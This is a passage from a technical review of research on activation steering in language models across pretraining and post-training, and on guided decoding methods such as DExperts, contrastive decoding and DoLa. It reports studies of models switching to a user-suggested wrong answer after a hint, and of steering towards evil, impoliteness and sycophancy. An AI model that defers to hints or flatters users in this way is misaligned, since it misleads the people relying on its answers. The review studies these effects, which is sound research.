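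Steering strength could explain much more. She et al. used one fixed multiplier for all concepts and did not scale it to the length of the activations. If that length varied during pretraining as it did in Olmo 3, the same multiplier would have been a small push at some checkpoints and a destructive one at others.

Examples from the finished CrystalChat show how narrow the useful range can be. When the researchers added a happiness vector to the last seven layers with a multiplier of 40, it had no clear effect. With 11 layers, the reply was enthusiastically happy. With 15, the model didn't answer the user and instead asked whether they had liked "our text". An early checkpoint with slightly longer or shorter activation vectors could easily have fallen outside this range.

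The right multiplier also differs between models. In their discussion of limitations, She and colleagues write that the most pronounced effects needed a multiplier of about 10 in the Crystal models but only about 3 in Amber, which has the same number of layers and the same width. This may be because CrystalCoder multiplies its token vectors by 14.6 before the first layer, while Amber uses the standard Llama design. The multiplier of 10 is also hard to reconcile with the 40 in their description of the method.

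*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example. At similar nominal strengths, steering towards happiness moved the measured emotion by 16 units in a Llama 3.2 base model and by 7,591 in a Gemma 3 base model. The researchers mostly attribute such differences to how strongly each model's activations cluster in a few directions. Both figures measure changes in activations, so they don't show how much happier the generated text became.

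Scaling by activation length only partly solves the problem. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered early Apertus checkpoints towards evil, a coefficient of 0.5 made the text incoherent, so they used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 after that. The strength at which steering makes text incoherent can therefore change during training, even relative to the length of the model's activations. Such a change might partly explain why CrystalCoder became steerable late, but we can't tell without activation lengths and results at several strengths for each checkpoint.

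Fine-tuning could have delayed the onset too. She and colleagues fine-tuned their checkpoints so that they could hold a conversation, but this also trained them to reply politely, which works against anger. Supervised fine-tuning cut the effect of steering Olmo 3 towards impoliteness from 38 points to 2.5. Yet CrystalChat, which had much more fine-tuning, could still be steered towards anger, so politeness training can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps only the later checkpoints had an anger direction strong enough to survive fine-tuning.

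The inner-product scores for reasoning questions still rose over pretraining when the researchers made the fine-tuning learning rate ten times higher or ten times lower. But this test provides little evidence about emotions, and it doesn't compare steering with and without fine-tuning. Base models don't generally need fine-tuning before they can be steered. Olmo 3 didn't, and *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports successful emotion steering in five base models, including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Base models do, however, need a prompt that suits a model trained to continue text.

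The extraction method could explain why the onset looked so sudden. The first principal component is the direction in which the activation differences vary most, whether or not that direction represents the target concept. Suppose the differences vary by 4 units in an irrelevant direction throughout training. In the anger direction, at right angles to it, their variation grows from 1 to 2, 3 and then 5 units over four checkpoints. The first principal component is then the irrelevant direction at the first three checkpoints and the anger direction at the fourth. The signal for anger grows steadily, but steering would start to work abruptly and the vector would change abruptly at the same time, as both did in CrystalCoder.

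The mean of the differences would have included some of the anger signal from the start. She et al. note that mean-difference vectors can give similar patterns of inner-product scores, which is evidence against this explanation. But they left comparing the steering results to future work, and vectors with similar scores may still steer differently. In the Llama chat model that Im and Li tested, the mean of the differences steered much better than the direction of greatest variance.

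The two studies also extract their vectors at different points. The CrystalCoder vectors come from a single token, just before the model states how intense an emotion is, while the Olmo 3 vectors come from passages the model writes in character. A direction for judging someone else's anger may not be the best one for producing angry text, particularly in a model that is still learning to interpret such prompts.

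The scoring scale is a less likely explanation. Comparing every reply with the finished assistant's could hide a weak early effect. But if Olmo 3's results were rescaled so that the final base model scored 10, evil would already score about 6 at 12.6 billion tokens, and impoliteness about 4. Effects of that relative size should have been visible in CrystalCoder.

So the published data rule out the token budget as the explanation, and make the choice of concept unlikely to be the explanation on its own. They can't separate the effects of steering strength, fine-tuning and extraction, or exclude a real difference between the models, which had different training data and architectures. The 68% figure shows when one procedure began to work on CrystalCoder, and is weak evidence that the model couldn't be steered earlier by other means.

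Amber would allow a better test. Liu and colleagues shuffled its 1.26 trillion tokens, divided them into 360 parts of about 3.5 billion each, and released a checkpoint for each part. She and colleagues have already measured emotion scores at every tenth of Amber's training and found a pattern like CrystalCoder's. Running both steering procedures on Amber's early checkpoints, with and without fine-tuning and at several scaled strengths, would distinguish between most of the remaining explanations.

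### Expressing a trait and being steerable towards it

Despite the gap in timing, both studies support the idea that concepts become steerable at different times. The evidence from CrystalCoder is weaker than it looks, because different emotions also needed different steering strengths. In the examples from CrystalChat, adding the vector to the last seven layers was enough to produce a furious reply, but sadness appeared only with eleven. The main experiments used ten layers for every emotion, so sadness may have seemed to become steerable late partly because the steering was too weak.

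The comparison between evil and impoliteness is fairer in Olmo 3, where both were steered at the same layer with the same coefficient. Both were steerable at 12.6 billion tokens, but the effect of steering soon levelled off for evil and kept growing for impoliteness. Humour was also late by another measure, since the model couldn't produce enough humorous text to build a vector until 21 billion tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is common online and simple to imitate, while humour takes more skill with language. This explanation would fit the link between frequency and linear encoding, but they did not count examples of either trait in the training data.

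Both studies also show that expressing a trait when prompted is different from being steerable towards it. CrystalCoder could express anger on request before the anger vector worked. In Olmo 3, the share of prompted continuations that showed a trait generally rose during pretraining, but it didn't track the strength of steering. Some vectors from checkpoints that rarely produced the trait steered as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints. Apertus seldom produced humour on request until its final checkpoints, yet steering towards humour worked better in Apertus than in Olmo 3.

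This is possible because the filter discards failed attempts. If only a few continuations out of 100 are funny, their average activation may still give a useful direction. But a prompt can affect the computation differently at every layer and token, so it may bring out a trait that no single fixed vector can. Being steerable by one method therefore doesn't guarantee being steerable by the other, although building vectors this way requires the model to express the trait at least occasionally.

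Even grammar and word meaning don't develop on a single timeline. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracks 12 linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, across 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. It trains probes to find the directions that encode each concept, then measures how sensitive the model's prediction error is to movement along those directions.

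The sensitivity measure is closely related to steering. If g is the gradient of the prediction error with respect to an activation, adding a small vector v to the activation changes the error by about g·v. For each concept, the researchers calculated the share of the total squared gradient that lies along the probe's directions. They compared this with the share expected for the same number of random directions, then subtracted the result for a probe trained on random labels. A high value means small pushes along the concept's directions have an unusually large effect on the model's predictions, though not necessarily the effect someone steering the model would want.

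This sensitivity peaked before the probes improved fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and nine of the 12 in the one-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, it peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, or roughly 0.1 to 2 billion tokens, for most of the grammatical and semantic concepts. The probes generally kept improving or levelled off, but sensitivity often fell again, and for some concepts it rose more than once. In a test of subject–verb agreement, sensitivity also peaked before the model's own grammar improved fastest.

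A concept can therefore be easy to read from a model's activations at a checkpoint where the concept's directions influence predictions less than they did earlier. Wang and colleagues did not steer the models, so their results don't show when these concepts became steerable.

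## What does post-training change?

Pretraining gives a base model usable directions for several traits. Researchers disagree about what happens to those directions when developers turn the model into an assistant. Some think post-training mostly selects among existing directions and changes how strongly each affects the output. Others think it can also create new directions and move or weaken existing ones.

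A transfer test can help separate these views. Researchers take a steering vector for a trait from a base model and add it to the assistant made from that model. If post-training only rescales the trait's direction, the base model's vector should still work, perhaps at a different strength. If post-training moves the direction, that vector should fail, while one built from the assistant should work. If both vectors have only weak effects, the assistant may have become less responsive to steering on that trait.

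### Steering an assistant with vectors from pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran this test on Olmo 3 7B. They added trait vectors from each pretraining checkpoint to the final base model and to the assistant after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Even vectors from the first 100 billion tokens steered the finished assistant.

Steering towards impoliteness had already lost most of its effect at SFT, while steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened only at DPO, then slightly more with reinforcement learning. The pattern was the same when the team built new vectors in the post-trained models, so outdated vectors don't explain it. DPO seems to have made the model less responsive to steering towards these traits, but it may also have made evil text scarcer, which would make a good new vector harder to build.

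The researchers conclude that pretraining sets a persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". Steering towards evil worked better after SFT than before, which doesn't fit this conclusion neatly. They attribute the increase to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models, but that can't explain the rise in the transfer test, where every vector came from a base model. A change of format might explain it, since the assistants answered in chat format and the base model didn't. The assistants' steering coefficients also differed from the base model's. The comparison between SFT and DPO is more reliable because both models used the chat format.

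In Apertus-8B, post-training weakened steering less, and most early vectors still worked on the assistant. The exception was evil, where vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant, although some had steered the checkpoints they came from. Apertus saw about 15 trillion tokens in all, so only evil vectors from roughly the last 13% of pretraining transferred well. A direction that steers an early checkpoint doesn't always steer the assistant, even if the version from the end of pretraining does.

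### Truth carries over better than refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models from several families. For Llama 3.1 8B, they built a difference-of-means vector for truth from each version and used these vectors to flip the model's verdict on other statements. They scored each vector by how much it changed the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible change. In Meta's post-trained assistant, the base model's vector scored between 0.66 and 0.90 on six sets of statements, and the assistant's own vector scored within 0.04 of it on every set.

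The refusal direction changed much more. Adding the assistant's own refusal vector made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's vector made it refuse only 8%. The same base vector made another model, Tulu 3 SFT, refuse 85%. Another group made Tulu 3 SFT from the same base model with different data. It is not an earlier stage of Meta's assistant, so this comparison doesn't show that the stages after SFT caused the difference.

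The base model's vector may not have represented refusal. Du and colleagues built it from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but the base model refused only about a fifth of the harmful ones, so the vector could mostly reflect what the requests were about. In that case, post-training created a refusal direction, or connected an existing direction for harm to refusing, more than it moved a refusal direction that was already there.

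The results for factual knowledge were mixed. The researchers replaced some of a model's activations on a false statement with activations from a true one, to see whether the model would then answer "TRUE". This nearly always worked when they put base model activations into a post-trained model, but it often failed in the other direction. The base model's representations of facts still worked after post-training, but post-training also added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

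In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in mathematics. They froze a model's weights and trained one steering vector per layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They then moved the vectors between versions of the same model. The table gives the resulting gain as a share of the gain from vectors trained in the receiving model.

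| Model | Base model's vectors in the assistant | Assistant's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 28% |

Vectors transferred forward better than backward in all three, possibly because the assistant's vectors rely on computations that post-training added. Forward transfer was still uneven. Vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 7B made the assistant worse, although they kept 74% of the gain in the base model.

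### How much of reinforcement learning is a constant shift?

The vectors trained by Sinii and colleagues are also evidence about what reinforcement learning changes, because they reproduced much of the gain from fine-tuning all the weights even though each vector is the same for every problem and token. In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, largely by making answers start with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of that vector's gain, so the model could already solve those problems if its answer began with "To".

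Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, tested the idea on image and video generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over many steps. At each step, it predicts a velocity, which is the direction in which to change the noisy image. Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW, so an input z gets the extra term ΔWz, which differs for every prompt and token. The researchers replaced all of this with constant vectors:

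h ← h + s

The vector s depends on the layer, whether the token belongs to the text or the image, whether the step is early or late, and whether the model's prediction is conditional or unconditional, but not on the prompt. For the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), this takes 188 vectors with about 289,000 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the weight update they replace.

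For each of eight public models tuned with reinforcement learning, the team fitted the vectors so that the frozen base model's velocities matched the tuned model's as closely as possible. The fitting never used the reward. For comparison, they built vectors by averaging the difference between the two models' activations. The table shows the share of the tuned model's reward gain that each method recovered.

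| Base model | What the reward measures | Averaged difference | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Predicted human preference | 61% | 91% |
| SD3.5-M, no penalty for drifting from the base model | Predicted human preference | 71% | 95% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct text in the image | 22% | 94% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects and arrangement | 12% | 96% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Predicted human preference | 65% | 90% |
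| FLUX.1-dev, all weights tuned | Predicted human preference, second scorer | 79% | 96% |
| Wan2.1 1.3B (video) | Predicted human preference | 59% | 112% |
| Wan2.2 5B (video), all weights tuned | Rule-based check of the task | 61% | 90% |

When a difference-of-means vector fails to steer a model, a different constant vector might still work. The difference-of-means vector explains almost none of the improvement in arranging objects, but a better constant vector explains nearly all of it. For predicted preference, the difference-of-means vectors pointed roughly the right way but were too short. For text, almost all of the useful shift was at right angles to them.

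How can the same vector help a model write "OPEN" on one sign and "BAKERY" on another? The prompt-specific work happens in the frozen network. Image tokens use attention to read from text tokens, by comparing their own query vector q with a key vector for each token. In a simplified version with one attention head, suppose steering shifts every text key by the same vector δ. The odds that an image token reads from the text are then multiplied by

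exp(q·δ / √d)

where d is the length of the query. Since q differs between tokens and prompts, so does the effect of the constant δ. To test whether this route matters, Meral and colleagues let image tokens in the steered model read the unsteered model's text keys and values. Only 21% of the gain in text accuracy and 11% of the gain in preference remained. The same replacement in the tuned models left 26% and 25%, which suggests that the weight updates act through much the same route.

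The researchers also trained the vectors directly with reinforcement learning, starting from zero. The vectors improved text accuracy and predicted preference slightly more than tuning the models did. In comparisons by 25 people, the steered images won about as often as the tuned models' images.

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. A constant shift is enough to produce most of the reward gain, but the tuned models may also have changed in ways that the reward doesn't measure. All eight models were trained with policy-gradient reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't cover preference optimisation methods such as DPO. Constant vectors were less effective at reproducing supervised fine-tuning that taught a model to draw six fictional people. They recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a small weight update with the same number of parameters recovered more.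 This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, while supervised training can add new content.

A single direction can crudely imitate one effect of SFT in a language model too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how often models switch to a wrong answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". They took the difference between the SFT model's and the base model's activations at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to the base model. On 120 test prompts, the steered base model chose the suggested wrong answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the SFT model. But without a hint, it answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the SFT model.

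### What each stage did to an existing mechanism

Gupta and colleagues also studied this weakness after post-training. In each of three assistants, eight attention heads accounted for 69% to 92% of the switches to a wrong answer, while random sets of eight accounted for at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into the assistant barely changed how often it switched, so alignment training had not put the behaviour in those weights.

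Most of the base models already followed hints in plain text, and SFT changed the format in which they did so. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, Llama 3.1 8B followed hints in chat format at least as often as Tulu 3 SFT, which was trained on 939,000 examples. A behaviour can therefore appear in an assistant as a side effect of learning the chat format, even if no training data rewards it.

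The final reinforcement-learning stage made Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models respond more strongly to hints than they did after DPO in 12 of 13 comparisons. To locate the change, the researchers ran one checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For suggested answers, this moved the effect of a hint 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Most of the difference therefore came from the attention patterns in those layers, or from something that depends on them.

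Reinforcement learning strengthened the response to hints in these models, while in Olmo 3 it slightly weakened the response to evil vectors. The effect of a training stage on a model's responsiveness depends on the behaviour and the training recipe. Meta's assistant was less susceptible to hints than the final Tulu 3 model, although both started from the same base model.

Their work also shows how prompt format can distort comparisons between base models and assistants. In chat format, post-training seemed to increase hint-following in four of six model pairs. But most of the base models could barely answer questions in that format, so they gave few correct answers that a hint could change. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four pairs. A steering comparison that changes the format along with the model could mislead in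 the same way, although hints differ from steering vectors.

### Are assistants easier or harder to steer?

Da Silva and colleagues compared 36 models and found that post-trained models did better on average than base models with function vectors but worse with task vectors. The advantage with function vectors was larger where the base model had done badly and when the vector combined more attention heads. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning spreads access to information over more of the network.

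That would help explain the result for function vectors but not the decline for task vectors. Post-training may put more information into the activation that a task vector overwrites, so overwriting it does more harm, but nobody has tested this. The scoring could also contribute. Scores are divided by the model's five-shot accuracy, so if post-training lowered that accuracy, steering would appear to improve even if the steered answers stayed the same.

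*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a clearer gain from post-training. It uses contrastive activation addition to make models that answer from retrieved documents decline to answer or point out a conflict. In OLMo, post-training made steering more effective without changing the depth at which it worked best, which the researchers interpret as strengthening an existing feature. Gains were smaller in instruction-tuned Qwen and Granite models, probably because a prompt alone already produced much of the behaviour. Steering had no effect on two models that always gave an answer, which the researchers attribute to a lack of instruction tuning. The test had only 80 examples, so it is better evidence of large differences than small ones.

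Post-training can make a behaviour it teaches, such as declining to answer, easier to steer, and one it discourages, such as rudeness, harder to steer. Averaging steerability across behaviours would hide both effects.

### Models that correct themselves while being steered

A model might also become harder to steer because it recovers partway through a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five assistants to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

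The researchers adjusted the strength of each vector so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama 3.3 70B started again and improved in 3.8% of about 4,900 steered responses. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. These figures count only explicit corrections such as "wait, that's not right", so they exclude responses that drift back to the topic without one.

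A model can apparently restart its response just from reading its own off-topic text, without detecting the steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the 70B model the beginning of an off-topic response, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Its corrections also succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering, so the vector made recovery harder.

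It is less clear why the model stays on topic after a restart. It may do so simply because it has just written on-topic text. The researchers compared three continuations under the same steering and scored each for relevance. The score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after on-topic text from an unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal process, or the words of a correction might be a stronger cue than ordinary text.

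Instructing the 70B model to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised its rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of self-correction was less effective. The model restarted more often, but each restart was no more likely to help.

### Noticing a vector is not the same as resisting it

Some models can report that a vector is present. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests this by adding a vector for a concept such as bread and asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. At the best setting, Gemma 3 27B answered yes to about 39% of injections, with no false alarms. Its base model answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not a vector was added, so its answers carried no information about the vector's presence.

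In OLMo 3.1 32B, this ability first appeared in the DPO checkpoint. Neither the base model nor the SFT model could tell the two cases apart. To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers fine-tuned the SFT model in several ways on 5,000 preference pairs. They measured the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which was −11.5 points before this training. DPO raised it to 14.4, and another method that contrasts better responses with worse ones raised it to 14.3. Training the model only to imitate the better responses gave −13.5. Applying DPO directly to the base model gave 8.4, so SFT wasn't necessary.

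The best evidence that post-training can create something new comes from Gemma. Researchers traced the model's ability to detect vectors to features that favour the answer "No" and become less active when a vector is present. This pattern was strong in the assistant and much weaker in the base model. Nobody had trained the models to detect vectors, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such a mechanism must have developed for another purpose.

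Training a model to detect steering can make it easier to steer. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven assistants to report steering vectors and name their concepts. Detection of unfamiliar concepts rose from at most 8% to between 43% and 95.5%. They then tested five of the models with vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question.

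| Model | Detection after training | Gave the steered answer before training | Gave the steered answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 14% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50% | 33% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24% | 29% |

One reason is that the original models often produced nonsense under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5 32B's responses were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent but often gave the wrong answers. Training had enabled them to tolerate stronger steering, which is one of the things steering needs to work. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also suspect that fine-tuning itself made the models less robust, so learning to detect vectors may not be the reason they became easier to steer.

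### Is it size or training?

Training clearly matters for detection, since the ability appeared between two checkpoints of the same 32-billion-parameter model. Size may also help, as Qwen3 235B detected vectors more often than Gemma 3 27B, but those models differ in much more than size. A model doesn't have to be large to learn the task. With direct training, Gemma 2 9B reached 91%, ahead of Llama 3 70B at 87%.

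McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training on self-correction. Their five models come from two families and are all assistants, so the study doesn't compare them with base models. The researchers also steered the 70B model relatively earlier, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% for the others. This left a larger share of the 70B network to respond to the vector.

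Larger models could also resist steering without correcting anything. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* repeated its bird test with a question about geography and one about planets on three smaller Gemma 3 models. The range of steering strengths that changed the answer without ruining the model's coding ability again shrank as model size increased. The author's preferred explanation was redundant recall of facts, but one commenter suggested that Google's safety training had made the open models hard to steer. The author thought this was unlikely to be deliberate but couldn't rule out that it was an accident.

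Tulu 3 would allow a better test of self-correction because it has public checkpoints from several post-training stages at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Steering all of them at the same relative depth would show whether self-correction requires a particular post-training stage, the larger size, or both.

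## Why does guided decoding help some language models and not others?

Guided decoding uses a second set of next-token scores to adjust the model's own. It doesn't change the model's activations, so it doesn't need a trait to have a usable direction in them. It works only if the two sets of scores differ in a useful way, and how they differ depends largely on training.

### Adding and subtracting scores

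The simplest version uses two extra models, an expert with more of the wanted attribute and an anti-expert with less:

z ← z + β(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the logits from the model being steered, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the expert and the anti-expert, and β sets the steering strength. Because softmax exponentiates logits, the formula multiplies each token's probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^β and then rescales the results to sum to one. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.3, the anti-expert gives it 0.1, and β is 2, the token's probability is multiplied by nine before rescaling.

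In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used this formula to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on about 160,000 toxic online comments and another on 1.4 million harmless ones from the same collection. Guidance reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic from 52% to 13%. The same pair of models also worked on a GPT-3 model, reducing the chance from 52% to 11%.

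The expert matters mostly because it cancels the style it shares with the other fine-tuned model. Both had learned to write like online commenters, so subtracting one from the other removes that style and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity. When the researchers used the original GPT-2 as the expert, toxicity still fell to 19%, but the text got worse. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts it, rose from 25 to 52, compared with 32 for the two fine-tuned models.

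Two later methods use the same kind of subtraction with different sources for the second signal.

| Method | Score for each token | What it assumes about training |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | z + β(z⁺ − z⁻) | All three models share a vocabulary, and the training of the two extra models differs mainly in the wanted attribute |
| Contrastive decoding | log p_strong − log p_weak | Both models share a vocabulary, and the weak one has the strong one's faults but fewer of its abilities |
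| DoLa | log q_last − log q_early | Factual answers gain probability gradually across the model's layers |

CFG is a related contrast, between one model's predictions with and without a condition.

### When the weak model is too good

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) started from the observation that small models repeat themselves and lose the topic more often than large ones. Dividing the large model's probabilities by the small model's should therefore favour what only the large model has learned. But the ratio is unreliable for very unlikely tokens. In one example, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had the highest ratio of all, with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the small one. The researchers therefore kept only tokens that met a plausibility threshold:

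p_strong(x) ≥ α · max p_strong

With α = 0.1, a token needs at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's first choice.

One contrastive decoding setup uses the smallest model in each family as the weak one, such as a 125-million-parameter model against one with 13 billion. *LightReasoner* (2025) notes that contrastive decoding needs a large enough gap in ability, which in practice often means a large gap in size. A gap in training also works. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) guided a 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 model with weak models that included three checkpoints of a 7B model. They combined the logits as z_strong + β(z_strong − z_weak), with β = 0.5, and tested the method on school mathematics problems.

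| Weak model | Tokens seen by the 7B checkpoint | Problems solved by the 65B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.0% |
| 7B, early checkpoint | 130 billion | 57.0% |
| 7B, later checkpoint | 300 billion | 56.8% |
| 7B, fully trained | 1.3 trillion | 49.9% |
| 1.5B, fully trained | – | 56.8% |

The three 7B checkpoints share an architecture, so the seven-point drop from the first to the last must come from the additional training. This is unusually direct evidence that training history affects guided decoding, although the history is that of the helper, not the model being steered. The evidence also comes from only one test at one strength. With the 1.5B helper, the 65B model's accuracy ranged from 57.7% at β = 0.25 to 44.6% at β = 1, so the fully trained 7B model might have done better at another setting.

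A contrast amplifies every difference between two models, including unwanted ones. When Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) contrasted Llama 1 33B with the 7B model in *DoLa*, the larger model's share of "I have no comment" answers rose from 38% to 63%. The prompt mentioned that reply as an option, and the researchers suspect that the contrast exaggerated the larger model's greater skill at following instructions. Contrastive decoding can also make models worse at recalling facts. In tests by O'Brien and Lewis, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 72.2% to 69.9%.

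### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", needs no second model. It relies on the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the last one:

q_ℓ = softmax(h_ℓ W_U)

Here W_U is the model's output matrix, so q_ℓ is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. Billa used the same operation to predict where steering vectors would work. The logit lens often gives sensible results because each layer only adds to the residual stream. But training fits W_U to final activations, so an earlier layer can contain information that the logit lens misses.

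Chuang and colleagues illustrate DoLa with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle", a plausible wrong answer, keeps a similar probability across the layers, while "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones. Subtracting an early layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's should therefore favour "Olympia". For each token, DoLa picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's, then applies the plausibility threshold from contrastive decoding.

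The DoLa paper reports that in Llama 1 7B, predictions for names and dates such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers. That fits the idea that later layers add factual knowledge, but a prediction that is still changing isn't necessarily becoming more accurate.

Invented probabilities show how much DoLa depends on the timing. The last column compares only the two city names.

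| | Early layer: Seattle / Olympia | Last layer: Seattle / Olympia | After the contrast: Seattle / Olympia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer emerges later | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 12.5% / 87.5% |
| Both answers emerge together | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 53% / 47% |

In the second row, the contrast divides both final probabilities by the same number, so "Seattle" keeps exactly the lead it already had.

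### DoLa on ten models

The original DoLa results came almost entirely from Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using two multiple-choice tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the single correct answer the highest probability. In FACTOR, the model picks the accurate continuation of a news article.

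| Model | TruthfulQA MC1, without → with DoLa | FACTOR, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 51% → 48% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 67% → 67% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 83% → 82% |
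| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 82% → 82% |

Only Llama 1 improved clearly on both tests. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR. These are each model's best scores after a search over layers and thresholds. That search favours DoLa, so poor default settings are unlikely to explain the lack of improvement elsewhere.

Even Llama 1's score of 0.32 depended on switching off the plausibility threshold (α = 0). At the usual α = 0.1, its best score was 0.25, about the same as without DoLa, and none of the other small models clearly improved with DoLa either.

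Chuang and colleagues had also reported 0.32 for Llama 1, with the threshold on, but their scoring favoured long answers. They added up log(q_last/q_early) over an answer's tokens without first converting the results back into probabilities. These values were all positive, so every extra token raised the total. Da Silva and colleagues found that this helped on questions where the correct answer was the longest. They could raise TruthfulQA scores without contrasting any layers, by adding a constant to every logit and skipping the softmax. With proper probabilities, Llama 1 scored 0.52 on MC2, which measures the probability given to all the correct answers together. This was lower than the original 0.64 but still well above the 0.41 it scored without DoLa.

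### Why contrasting layers often does nothing

To find out why, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both were low at first and then rose sharply from the same layer. This is the second case in the Seattle example, where an early layer gives no reason to prefer either answer. It would explain why so many models scored the same with DoLa as without it. The losses may arise because an early layer's tiny probabilities are not exactly equal, so dividing by them adds noise.

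The simultaneous rise doesn't explain why Llama 1 and Pythia improved on TruthfulQA, because the researchers describe it as common to the models they plotted and don't identify these two as exceptions. The curves also average over many questions, which could hide gradual emergence on some of them.

Da Silva and colleagues also measured how much each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs changed the residual stream. The stream settled early in some models and kept changing over more layers in others. The layer where it began to settle seemed to match the layer where answers emerged. These results support their view that models differ in how they build up a prediction, but don't show what made them differ.

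Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa did not make a small GPT-2 model more factual, and suggested that a model must be large enough to store distinct knowledge in different layers for DoLa to work. Size can't fully explain the difference, because DoLa helped Llama 1 7B on TruthfulQA but made Llama 2 70B and Qwen 2 72B worse.

### Looking for the cause in training

OLMo's answers were already emerging late at its 100-billion-token checkpoint, so midtraining didn't create the pattern in that model. A large number of training tokens is probably not necessary either. DoLa improved Pythia's TruthfulQA score even though Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, three times as many. The early data, the architecture or the optimisation settings could all be responsible, but comparing OLMo's checkpoints can't separate their effects because the checkpoints share all three.

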